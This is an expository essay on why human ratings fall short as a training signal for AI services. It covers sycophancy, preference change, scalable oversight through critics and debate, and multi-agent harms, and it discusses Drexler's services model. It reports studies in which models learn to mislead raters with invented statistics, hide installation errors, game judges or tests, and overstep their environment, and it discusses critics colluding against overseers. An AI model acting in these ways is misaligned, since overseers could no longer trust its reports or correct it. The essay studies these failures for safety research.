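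Estimating the benefit "if followed" is also hard because developers see results only for people who did follow the advice. Suppose that half of all parents would gain 10 units from counting and the other half, who have less time, would gain 2. The true average is 6. If the wording of the advice puts off the busy parents, the average among those who follow it rises to 10, so the app gets a higher score even though the busy parents miss out on a modest benefit. A careless version of the proposal therefore brings back the incentive to influence who accepts the advice. Randomised trials can correct this, but only when participants do what they are assigned to do.

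Someone must also judge the benefit, and if the app asks the parents, flattery can affect their answers. Drexler's proposal covers how developers train an adviser, but customers still choose which adviser to use, so an honest app that says "count everything" may lose users to one that says they are doing wonderfully.

### Whether preferences are the right target

All these repairs try to get closer to the user's intended preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. On its account, people construct preferences from their values, their reasons and the norms around them, often on the spot. Some values share no common scale, so a person torn between honesty and kindness to a friend may have no hidden ranking for a reward model to learn. Since people disagree and affect one another, adding up their preferences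 is also not obviously a fair way to decide what an AI system should do.

They propose that AI systems should meet standards that fit their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. The idea is familiar from human work. A dietitian who sees the father tells him about carbohydrates because that is part of the job, without trying to infer from his behaviour whether he would like to hear it. A good reference librarian includes a relevant study even if the reader will dislike its conclusion. A standard for the research assistant could likewise require it to report the main evidence on both sides, however many thumbs-down ratings it got from annoyed readers.

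Developers can test a service against standards before release, and people who never use the service can help set them. Standards also provide some resistance to sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already had a rule against sycophancy. But OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before launch, so the rule did not stop the update.

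One argument for informed preferences is that they explain what makes a standard good. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's actual preferences from those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. He held that only the second kind should count. On this view, the dietitian's duty to mention carbohydrates is good because clients who understood diabetes would want it. Professional standards can go badly wrong when nobody checks them against the wishes of the people they serve. In 1961 the physician Donald Oken found that most of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Those doctors were following the standards of their role, and what patients wanted to know was a good reason to change those standards.

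Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that they want the people affected to negotiate the standards, which the cancer patients of 1961 never did. That reply answers the historical example but narrows the dispute, because people who negotiate presumably argue for what they want after reflection.

The two views still conflict in some cases. Suppose a novelist knows that her draft is weak and asks a chatbot for a week of pure encouragement, because criticism would make her stop writing. She has the relevant information and has thought about it, so her informed preference supports the flattery, while a standard for literary editors might forbid it. Here the preference seems the better guide, provided that nobody mistakes the praise for an assessment. If she asks the chatbot to write flattering reviews under invented readers' names, her informed preference might be just as firm, but the reviews would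 harm other people, so the standard is the better guide.

Nobody can observe a person's informed preferences, the ones she would have with full information, so developers have to predict them. They may then use a confident prediction as an excuse to overrule her. Informing people also changes them. Someone who learned everything about wine might despise the cheap bottle she now enjoys, and it isn't clear that her present self would be better off with an expensive one.

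### Services that change what people want

Using a service over time can also change people. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the Importance of Preference Change*, called for researchers from several disciplines to study how AI systems change people's preferences and which changes are acceptable. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their two-part model of the video viewer leaves this out. In their model, past viewing never changes what the user enjoys, whereas in models of addiction, past use affects how much a person gets from the next dose.

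Suppose a parent wants balanced summaries of the evidence on four-day school weeks. If the research assistant supplies them for a year, her wishes stay as they are. If it leans a little further each month towards the good news that she tends to reread, she comes to want slanted summaries and to find balanced ones irritating. On an invented scale from 0 to 10, she might judge the two years like this:

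| | By her wishes at the start | By her wishes at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A year of balanced summaries | 7 | 7 |
| A year of slanted summaries | 3 | 9 |

A developer who measures satisfaction at the end of the year will choose the slanted summaries. Asking later protects people from momentary impulses, but it makes matters worse here because by then the service has partly shaped the person who answers. A system trained over long periods could learn to change its users because that is easier than serving them, even if no one planned it.

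Judging by her wishes at the start would prevent this, but it would also count against education. A reader who finds margins of error tedious in January may have learned by December why they matter, and be glad of it. In January she would also have given those summaries a 3. The figures in the table would be identical, so no rule that uses only her ratings at the start and the end can distinguish the two cases.

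The difference lies in how the change came about. The reader who learned about margins of error could find out how the assistant had taught her and would probably approve. The parent might feel differently if she learned that her summaries had grown rosier because she lingered over good news. Developers can ask users directly, by showing them how a service has adapted to them and offering to undo it. It is best to ask early, because after a year of slanted summaries the parent may see the explanation and decide that the assistant has simply got to know her.

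## Judging work that people cannot check

A headteacher asks the research assistant whether a four-day week would lower test scores at her school. She wants an accurate answer, and would still want one after reflection, but she can't tell whether the report gives her one. It runs to 30 pages, half the studies it cites use statistical methods she never learned, and she can't see which documents the search service found but left out.

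If she rates the report anyway, her rating mostly records how accurate it looked.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers harder to spot. They trained two small language models, one to answer questions about passages of several thousand words and the other to write programs. The first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

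For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted as right, before training | After | Judgements that were mistaken, before training | After |
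|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, the raters ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort.

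The trained model made up statistics that raters found convincing. It also defended its wrong answers consistently, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled raters far less often.

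The experiment has a serious flaw, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, found that the training code had cut the passages short. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened texts, and it classified 86 to 88 per cent as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passages. When a model cannot find the right answer and the reward score cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training can teach the model little except how to sound right. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

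Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment based on Arena votes, using full passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. They did not repeat the tests with human raters, and they still think training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead people.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, includes the original researchers' reply. They say that withholding the passage from the reward model was realistic because real raters have no time to check long articles either. They add that popular training software often cuts texts short. The first point describes many raters well. But a developer who discovered that a service could not read the documents it was being asked about would fix that before training it. The study is therefore good evidence of what happens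 when neither the service nor the judge can see the relevant text, but much weaker evidence about ordinary training.

Other work also supports this, but does not establish how large the effect is. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with the top rating to more than 80 per cent. It also produced more unverified claims and more *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements.

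A capable model might learn what its raters meant to reward despite their mistakes. Jan Leike, who led research on this problem at OpenAI, described a test of this in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024). A small model stood in for the human rater and labelled data for a larger one. The larger model did clearly better than the small model on ordinary language tasks, but only slightly better at predicting people's preferences. Leike took this as some evidence that plain human feedback will not be enough for much more capable models, though he noted that people make different mistakes from small models.

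### When the rater sees only part of what happened

The headteacher would have trouble even with unlimited time and a degree in statistics, because she sees only the report and not the searches behind it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what training does in this situation.

Let G be the true value of everything a service did on a task. The rater sees only part of it, guesses the rest, and arrives at an expected value, G_obs. Averaged over many tasks,

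average G_obs = average G + overestimation − underestimation

Overestimation is the average of G_obs − G, counting only the tasks where the rater's guess is too high. Underestimation is the average of G − G_obs, counting only those where it is too low.

Training on the rater's comparisons raises the left-hand side. Suppose it produces a service that looks better than the truly best one but is worse. Average G_obs has then gone up and average G has gone down, so overestimation minus underestimation must have grown. That can happen in two ways:

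- The rater overestimates the service more. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*.
- The rater underestimates the service less, because the service spends effort on looking good. They call this *overjustification*.

At least one of the two must occur, even if the rater reasons sensibly and provides unlimited comparisons. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

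Their example of deceptive inflation is an assistant that installs software while a rater reads the log. The assistant can add a command that discards error messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 per cent of installations work. A working installation is worth 5, one that fails with visible errors is worth −5, and one that fails with hidden errors is worth −7.5, because the user discovers the problem later. If the program does not appear in the log, the rater thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden failure and an 80 per cent chance that the assistant didn't try, which is worth 0. The rater therefore values such a log at −1.5.

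| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.4 |
| Does not install | 0 | −1.5 |

Training will reinforce hiding the errors. With these figures, it would stop doing so only if the rater thought a log showing no errors meant a hidden failure more than two-thirds of the time.

A suspicious rater causes the opposite problem. If a successful installation normally prints nothing to the log, and the rater takes this to mean the assistant did no work, the assistant learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends her entire weekly hour with her adviser proving how hard she worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

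Developers could correct for this if they knew what raters believe when they see each log. In four small simulations, the correction led to the best behaviour three times, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same with or without the command that discards errors, so no one could tell from the rater's choices how much worse it was to use the command.

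The more obvious remedy is to show raters more of the work. The research assistant could list every document it opened and every one it rejected, but the list would be very long, and the headteacher would need help to read it.

### Splitting one judgement into several checks

Other AI services could provide that help. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed *recursive reward modelling* in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Developers first train a service on a task that people can judge unaided. That service then helps people judge a harder task, so developers can train a second service on that task, and so on. The proposal rests on the assumption that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. In one of the proposal's examples, one system writes research papers and another reviews whether the experiments were done properly and reported accurately.

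In the research assistant, developers could replace the question "Is this report right?" with four narrower ones and train a helper for each:

| Question | What the helper shows the headteacher | How people can judge the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Are the sources sound? | Cited documents that are missing, withdrawn or out of date | Look up the document |
| Are the figures right? | Each figure next to the sentence it came from | Compare the two |
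| Do the studies support the conclusion? | A plain note on whether each study compared similar schools | Ask statisticians to judge a sample of the notes |
| Is anything missing? | Relevant studies that the report leaves out | Ask librarians to search a few topics thoroughly |

The headteacher reads the report alongside the helpers' findings, then rates the report. Developers train the summariser on such ratings. If the third helper's notes are also hard to judge, another helper can support it by finding the page where each study describes its schools.

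Leike and colleagues warn that the checks must cover everything that matters, since training can make any unchecked part of the work worse. If the developers leave out the last row of the table, the summariser can do better on the checks by dropping the most awkward studies, because a study that isn't in the report can't fail a check. Leike and colleagues suggest that one service propose the list of checks and another look for gaps in it.

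False alarms are a more ordinary problem. Suppose a report contains 40 claims, one of them wrong, and a helper flags 90 per cent of wrong claims but also 5 per cent of right ones. On average it raises about two false alarms and 0.9 correct flags per report, so roughly two flags in three are mistaken. The headteacher will soon stop reading the flags unless each comes with evidence she can check in a few seconds.

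### Critics and debate

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) notes that even experts often find it hard to verify AI-generated solutions. A *critic*, a model trained to point out flaws in another system's work, can help them see where to look.

In an experiment that Leike described, people planted bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and OpenAI trained a critic to find them. The critic missed far fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT did. The researchers then asked people to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them. People who had the critic's help did somewhat better on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

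Besides training critics, developers can use planted flaws to measure how well people judge. Even when nobody knows whether a report on school weeks is accurate, a copy in which a developer has reversed the sign of one result is almost certainly worse. The share of raters who notice the flaw roughly indicates how far their ratings can be trusted. Leike cautions that artificial flaws may not resemble the ones that models make.

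Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI system chooses between the answers. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. If one system cites an uncorrected draft of a study, the other can point to the correction.

Debate is usually compared with a single adviser who argues for one answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technical subjects that few of them knew well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who had three turns of at most 100 words each. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

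| Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

People's judgments were clearly more accurate after they read debates than before. But these people started below chance, which left them more room to improve. Their final score was only about 9 points above that of people with one adviser, and with about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, that gap could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) strengthens the case for debate. In that study, people judged disputed claims about COVID-19, on which many held firm views, and debate again did better than a single adviser, by 10 per cent overall.

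After a debate, people's confident judgements were right more often than their judgements overall. Across two of the experiments by Carro and colleagues, 61 per cent of all judgements after the debate were right, compared with 75 per cent of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Developers could train only on the confident judgements, but they would have to discard nearly three-quarters of the judgements they had paid for.

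The single adviser in these experiments is a weak baseline because researchers assign it the wrong answer half the time. Real AI services are usually right, at least on the questions people ask them, so a person can do well by believing everything they say. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this harder comparison in *Confirmation bias*, with 192 people and an older GPT model that was right on three questions out of four. The questions covered medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of an invented language.

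People answered 55 per cent of questions correctly unaided and 71 per cent after talking to the model. They would have got 75 per cent right by accepting all its answers. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, a simple form of debate. They got 73 per cent right, compared with 69 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, the cases that matter most to a developer looking for errors. But a rater who learns to doubt the model more also rejects some of its correct answers. In a second study, people who could check the system's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

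Neither study shows that people with help can correct an AI system that is right 99 per cent of the time. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they had knowledge that the model lacked. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

Developers need far more judgements than people can supply, so they often use AI judges. Debate had mixed results with these judges in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. A weak judge may be easier to talk out of a correct answer.

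*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a setup closer to training. A weaker AI judge scores a stronger model's proposed answer to a problem, with or without a critic's argument. Debate helped the judge. The paper also cites an earlier comparison of supervision methods in four games, in which debate did best but every method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger. Carro and colleagues cite two training experiments from 2026. In one, debate led to less reward gaming than ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, debate improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

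### Helpers with the same blind spots

All these arrangements use AI systems to judge AI systems, so a helper's mistakes can pass upward. If the figure-checker wrongly approves percentages that should be percentage points, the headteacher gives those reports higher ratings, and the summariser learns to write more of them. If the summariser later becomes a helper for a larger task, it carries the mistake with it. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors grow from level to level or later checks can reduce them. They also point out that the person does a smaller share of the judging with each added level, so she has fewer chances to notice mistakes.

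Drexler's 2019 report considers a more alarming version of this objection, in which very capable AI systems collude to deceive the people who consult them. In section 20 he argues that such collusion would be fragile. A single honest critic can expose a false answer, so a deception works only if every capable critic takes part. Developers can make this very difficult by using critics with different designs and training, making them compete, and giving them no shared memory in which collusion could develop.

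This argument is persuasive about deliberate collusion. But critics can also make the same mistake without colluding, because they learned it from the same web pages, and separating their memories does nothing to prevent that.

Suppose three critics each miss 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, only one error in 1,000 gets past all three. If half of each critic's misses come from a blind spot all three share, about one in 20 gets past them, and adding a fourth critic with the same blind spot would hardly help. The headteacher cannot tell from three approvals whether the critics share a blind spot.

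Two studies suggest that AI models often share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. They did so more often when they shared a developer or underlying architecture, and also when both were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure of similarity and also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. It found, too, that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A developer who uses the three best AI critics available may therefore get less protection than three independent critics would provide.

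Diversity among judges still seems to help. Carro and colleagues compared panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with panels drawn from five models by three companies. After a debate, the judges on each panel discussed their verdicts. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, while the accuracy of the uniform panels fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent. Outnumbered judges with the right answer gave in more often than those with the wrong answer in the uniform panels, but less often in the mixed panels.

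This supports Drexler, with some reservations. The mixed panels were more accurate to begin with, and the researchers told each judge which general belief to start from, so part of the disagreement came from their instructions. With three judges instead of seven, the advantage of mixed panels was small enough to be due to chance.

Debate between two copies of one model has a related weakness. Assigning them opposite sides means that one copy will challenge each claim the other makes, but its objections are limited to what the model has learned. If neither copy has learned that a well-known study was later corrected, the debate won't reveal the correction.

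Using different suppliers is thus only one way to make the critics diverse, and perhaps not the best. The research assistant's critics could also work from different evidence. One could read only the original documents, another could recalculate the figures with ordinary software, and a third could search for corrections published since. A program that adds up a column of numbers is not trained on web text, so it cannot repeat a false claim that a language model picked up there. Developers can also plant errors and record which critics miss the same ones.

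### Results that can be checked directly

Some work avoids much of this problem because nobody has to be persuaded that it is right. A proof-checking program accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, however elegant the proof is. Software can run tests on a program, and developers can compare a weather forecast with the next day's weather. They can then use these results as the reward instead of people's opinions of the work.

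A direct check covers only what it measures, though. In the programming task that Wen and colleagues used, the reward also came from tests, but only the two easiest. One program written after training passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the version from before training, yet it passed every test the rater wrote. A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, but not that the formal statement matches the intended question. A service that is allowed to edit its own tests can pass them without doing the task.

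Sometimes people could check work directly but shouldn't. Leike gives the example of letting an AI agent act to find out whether its actions would harm someone.

Training on checkable tasks can also make a service's answers easier to judge. Leike described a training game based on school mathematics, where the correct answers are known. One model was trained to solve problems correctly and convince a small checking model. Another was trained to convince the same checker of wrong solutions, and the checker learned to tell the two apart. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution also became faster and more accurate at judging the first model's work. Training only for correct answers made people less accurate. However, the first model solved fewer problems than it could have. Leike suggested having a model first solve the problem in its own way and then write a readable solution,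 but his team had not tried this.

Software can check that a sentence quoted in the research assistant's report appears in the document and that the percentages add up, but it can't decide whether three weak studies should outweigh one strong one. For such judgments, the developers still need experts to assess a sample of reports slowly, and helpers whose verdicts are close enough to the experts' to be useful on the rest.

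Preference feedback is needed even when every fact can be checked. Two programs can pass the same tests while one is much easier for the next programmer to change. Two accurate reports can differ in whether they answer the headteacher's question, cover schools like hers and make sense to someone without statistical training. She is a good judge of all three, so the developers can ask her about them and use the checks to assess accuracy. It is safest to remove reports that fail a check before she compares them, because she might otherwise choose a clear, well-organised report that contains a false figure.

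## Harms that ratings do not record, and other safeguards

Suppose the checks work, and the headteacher gets an accurate report, understands it, and would still be glad of it after long reflection. Her rating is then about as good as a rating can be, but it covers only what one answer did for one person. It leaves out the effect on the pupil named on page 12, the effect of ten thousand such reports over ten years, the accident that happens once in 100,000 requests, and whatever else the assistant did with the school's password while working.

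### People who never rate the service

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes externalities as uncompensated costs to third parties that market prices do not reflect. One of its examples is false AI-generated text, which is cheap to produce but leaves other people to check it, correct it and rebuild trust. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that orders supplies for a business. The order changes a rival's revenue and, if the item matters for safety, the risk to workers. Only the business that delegated the order is likely to rate the agent.

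Users can also harm one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. Doctors' appointments are a more serious case. Suppose 100 patients a week need a doctor at a clinic that has 80 appointments. Without AI assistants, they phone when they fall ill, and 80 get appointments.

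Now an assistant appears that books appointments weeks ahead in case its user falls ill. It cancels the ones she doesn't need, often too late for the clinic to fill them. If half the patients have the assistant, 10 appointments a week go unused, and if all of them do, 20 go unused. Patients who have it always get in ahead of those who don't:

| Patients with the assistant | Patients seen, out of 100 | Chance of being seen with the assistant | Chance without it |
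|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 80 | 100% | 80% |
| Half | 70 | 100% | 40% |
| Almost all | 60 | 60% | 0% |

In every row, a patient does better with the assistant than without it, so an honest and well-informed user will rate it highly. Yet once everyone has it, each patient's chance of seeing a doctor has fallen from 80 to 60 per cent. More ratings would not reveal this fall. Someone would have to compare the first row with the last, but no user chooses between those rows, because each controls only her own assistant.

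The same patients would probably vote for a rule against speculative bookings, which would restore everyone's 80 per cent chance. But each would still prefer an assistant that broke the rule for her.

Language models have also had trouble managing shared resources. Hammond and colleagues describe a benchmark, GovSim, that tested 15 models on sharing a fishery, sharing a pasture and limiting industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may share better. But if users choose assistants by their own results, an assistant that leaves appointments for other people is at a disadvantage.

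Developers could also ask outsiders for their opinions, but they would first have to work out who the outsiders are. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that an assistant often doesn't know what bystanders want, and that bystanders' aims vary widely.

### Slow harms and rare ones

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* also warns of small effects that add up. An assistant or robot in a shared space may help its user repeatedly, each time leaving someone else with slightly fewer options. No single action is worth a complaint, but after a year the other person may have lost opportunities she would have wanted later.

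Comparisons between services are especially bad at detecting slow harm. Suppose AI research assistants answer questions so well that readers stop visiting the local newspapers the answers draw on. The newspapers lose money and some close, so every assistant's answers about local schools get worse. A user who compares two assistants will see no change, because both have declined equally, and the gap between their Bradley–Terry scores will stay the same.

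Ratings also miss rare accidents because the sample of rated answers is usually too small to include one. If a service causes a serious accident once in 100,000 requests and developers collect ratings of 10,000 answers, there is a 90 per cent chance that the sample contains no accidents. Developers would need about 300,000 consecutive answers without an accident to be 95 per cent sure that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000. At 10 million requests a day, a service with that rate would cause about 100 accidents a day.

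Even if an accident turns up in the sample, it hardly affects the score. A thumbs-down counts the same whether the user disliked a joke or lost her savings, and one more among 10,000 ratings lowers approval by 0.01 percentage points.

Drexler is more hopeful about rare errors because one correction improves every copy of a service. If the makers of N self-driving cars promptly correct the cause of each new error, each car has at most a 1-in-N chance of being the one that makes it, which is a tiny risk in a fleet of a million. But someone has to notice the error, and the first accident has to be small enough to learn from. The argument also fails if a faulty update reaches every car at once.

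### What happens outside the rated exchange

Users rate the answer they see, but an agent that can run programs or use their accounts may have done much more than produce that answer. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) reports that agents with vague goals have altered their working environment to reach those goals, in ways that should have been off limits. If the task gets done and nothing visibly breaks, the user has no reason to give the agent a low rating.

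Some harm comes from several exchanges together rather than from any one of them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from computer security, in which an assistant explains how an unfamiliar system is built, interprets its logs and adapts existing code to it. Each request may be permissible by itself, and a user who is planning an attack will presumably rate the help highly.

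### Effects between services

*Distributional AGI Safety* observes that researchers designed most alignment methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, for a single powerful system. Groups of agents can behave in harmful ways that are hard to predict from examining each agent individually, and it is difficult to hold anyone accountable because so many parties are involved. Several of these effects matter when AI services are selected by human approval.

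Small errors add up as work passes from one service to the next. Hammond and colleagues took 100 news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour, and answered the questions from each new version. It got about 96 per cent right at first and under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost only about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers, so a reader who compared one version with the next might well have preferred the newer one for its style. Current models would probably lose less at each step.

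Approval can also make a whole network fragile by sending everyone to the same service. If 1,000 schools spread themselves evenly across ten equally good summarisers, each with a 1 per cent chance of developing a serious fault this year, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least 100 schools get faulty summaries. If they all follow one ranking and choose the same summariser, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do. Each school's own risk is 1 per cent either way, so none has a reason to rate the popular summariser lower. But a government that is relying on schools' reports to decide on the four-day week has a good reason to want the schools spread out. To guard against such shared failures, Hammond and colleagues recommend using diverse underlying models and releasing updates gradually.

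The speed at which AI assistants act also causes problems. Hammond and colleagues mention assistants that constantly switch their users to better products. An assistant that moves savings to whichever bank pays the most interest will please its user, but if millions of assistants withdraw savings from the same bank in one afternoon, the bank may fail.

The harm can occur without anyone wanting it. Developers, customers and regulators choose which models to use, copy or ban, and Hammond and colleagues compare these choices to natural selection. The booking assistant spreads because patients like it, even if nobody at the company that makes it wants doctors to sit idle.

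*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* concludes that alignment has to be established again at each level of organisation, because it does not carry over from the parts to the whole. The paper admits that the evidence is incomplete, since the studies it cites define alignment in different ways and none showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The booking assistants at the clinic show why the definition matters. If alignment means doing what the user wants, every assistant is aligned and the group still does harm. If it also means giving weight to other patients, none of the assistants was aligned to begin with.

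### The dispute over Drexler's model

In his 2019 report, Drexler argued that a system of services could avoid many of the dangers people expect from a single, all-purpose agent. Anything a service does beyond its bounded task wastes resources, so developers who optimise its performance will tend to remove such behaviour. Monitoring after release can catch bad effects that the approval models did not predict.

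He did not claim that this would make the system safe. He wrote that effective human oversight is "not enough to avoid enormous problems", since even systems that provide what people think they want can have bad results. He also warned that connected services might start to behave like a dangerous agent that nobody had designed. He thought it would be particularly difficult to deal with people who deliberately build agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

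Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler, gave his main objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo doubted that people could divide many complex tasks into clear parts. While writing his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. He didn't object to AI systems with many modules, but he argued that modules that had learned their own ways of working together would outperform those with roles people can specify or even understand. Drexler's argument depends on each service having a known task, since otherwise, Ngo wrote, one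 could call each lobe of the human brain a service.

Ngo also worried about the component that combines the services. To handle new tasks, this overseer would need to know a lot about the world and follow long, complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, in which case the disagreement is about whether such an overseer could compete.

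Ngo also expected people to be removed from the system because it would run more efficiently without them. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's strategy or on another's way of carrying it out, there is no obvious reason to keep the chief executive, and the remaining system may have the goal of maximising shareholder value. By Ngo's account, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it a more relevant threat than the others. But Drexler's report gives a reason to expect it less often. Competition may force people to hand over fast decisions, such as financial trades, but strategic decisions allow more time. A system that can make excellent decisions can instead offer leaders excellent options, so they can keep their authority without giving up much.

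That is plausible for a board of directors, which has time and wants to stay in charge, but less so for ordinary users, who choose between assistants partly by how little trouble they cause. An assistant that stops to ask permission will probably get lower ratings than one that finishes the job without asking, at least until something goes wrong. Selecting assistants by ratings would then help push people out of decision-making.

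Despite these criticisms, Ngo thought a system of services was much less likely than a unified agent to cause an existential catastrophe. But he expected that someone would eventually build a unified agent and that it would outcompete the services.

In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Matthew Barnett criticised the report for leaving out foundation models, which he thought change the risks as well as the economics. If every task cost $1 trillion to automate, companies would automate tasks one at a time. But if a general model cost $999 billion and adapting it to each task cost only $1 billion more, they could go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything. That would leave much less time to learn from people's experience of one service before the next arrived.

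Barnett also expected only a few companies to be able to afford the leading models. A fault in one model could then spread to services throughout the economy, but a few developers are also easier to control than thousands, and he thought the two effects roughly cancelled out. They cancel out only if someone uses that control. A fault in a shared model is easy to repair in one place, but comparing services will not reveal it if they all have it.

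One reader of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argued that copies of a model share values and memories, have no rival factions, and would therefore behave much more like one agent than like Drexler's economy of services. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service and that its copies were not coordinating to achieve long-term goals. He also expected specialisation to create variety. If the reader is right about future systems, having one copy supervise another provides little protection.

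Charlie Steiner criticized Drexler's model on political grounds in his post *Take 6: CAIS is actually Orwellian*. He argued that bounded services could stay in charge only if nobody could upset the system by building a dangerous agent. Steiner thinks that people would therefore have to lose their current freedom to build AI systems, along with unfiltered access to the most capable services. In his view, those who already hold power would get the best AI and use it to keep their position, with thorough surveillance of everyone else. He still preferred this to human extinction.

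A commenter asked why the criticism applied to Drexler in particular, since any plan to stop people from building rogue AI seems to have the same implication. Steiner conceded that the criticism wasn't very specific to Drexler, though he had not found the implication obvious. The problem remains even if other plans share it, because surveillance is a service that can please its customers while harming people who never get to rate it. The safeguards therefore also need to include some protection for outsiders.

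### What developers can add to feedback

Written rules can protect people who give no ratings. Some developers train their models on a *constitution*, a list of principles that people or other models use to judge the answers. For the booking assistant, a single rule would be enough: book only for a patient who needs an appointment now. Somebody would still have to interpret that rule, since a woman who is eight months pregnant may not need a doctor today but would be right to book one for next month. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* suggests, as a starting point, that agents should not do anything that would be illegal for their users to do. That rules out a lot, but not speculative bookings. There has been little need for a law against reserving tables at many restaurants at once, because hardly anyone had the patience to do it by phone.

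Limits on what a service can do are cruder than rules but harder to evade. The clinic's software can refuse a second booking from the same patient, however persuasive her assistant is. A research assistant without access to email can't write to anyone in the user's name. These limits work even if training has gone wrong, so they are useful against behaviour that users never see.

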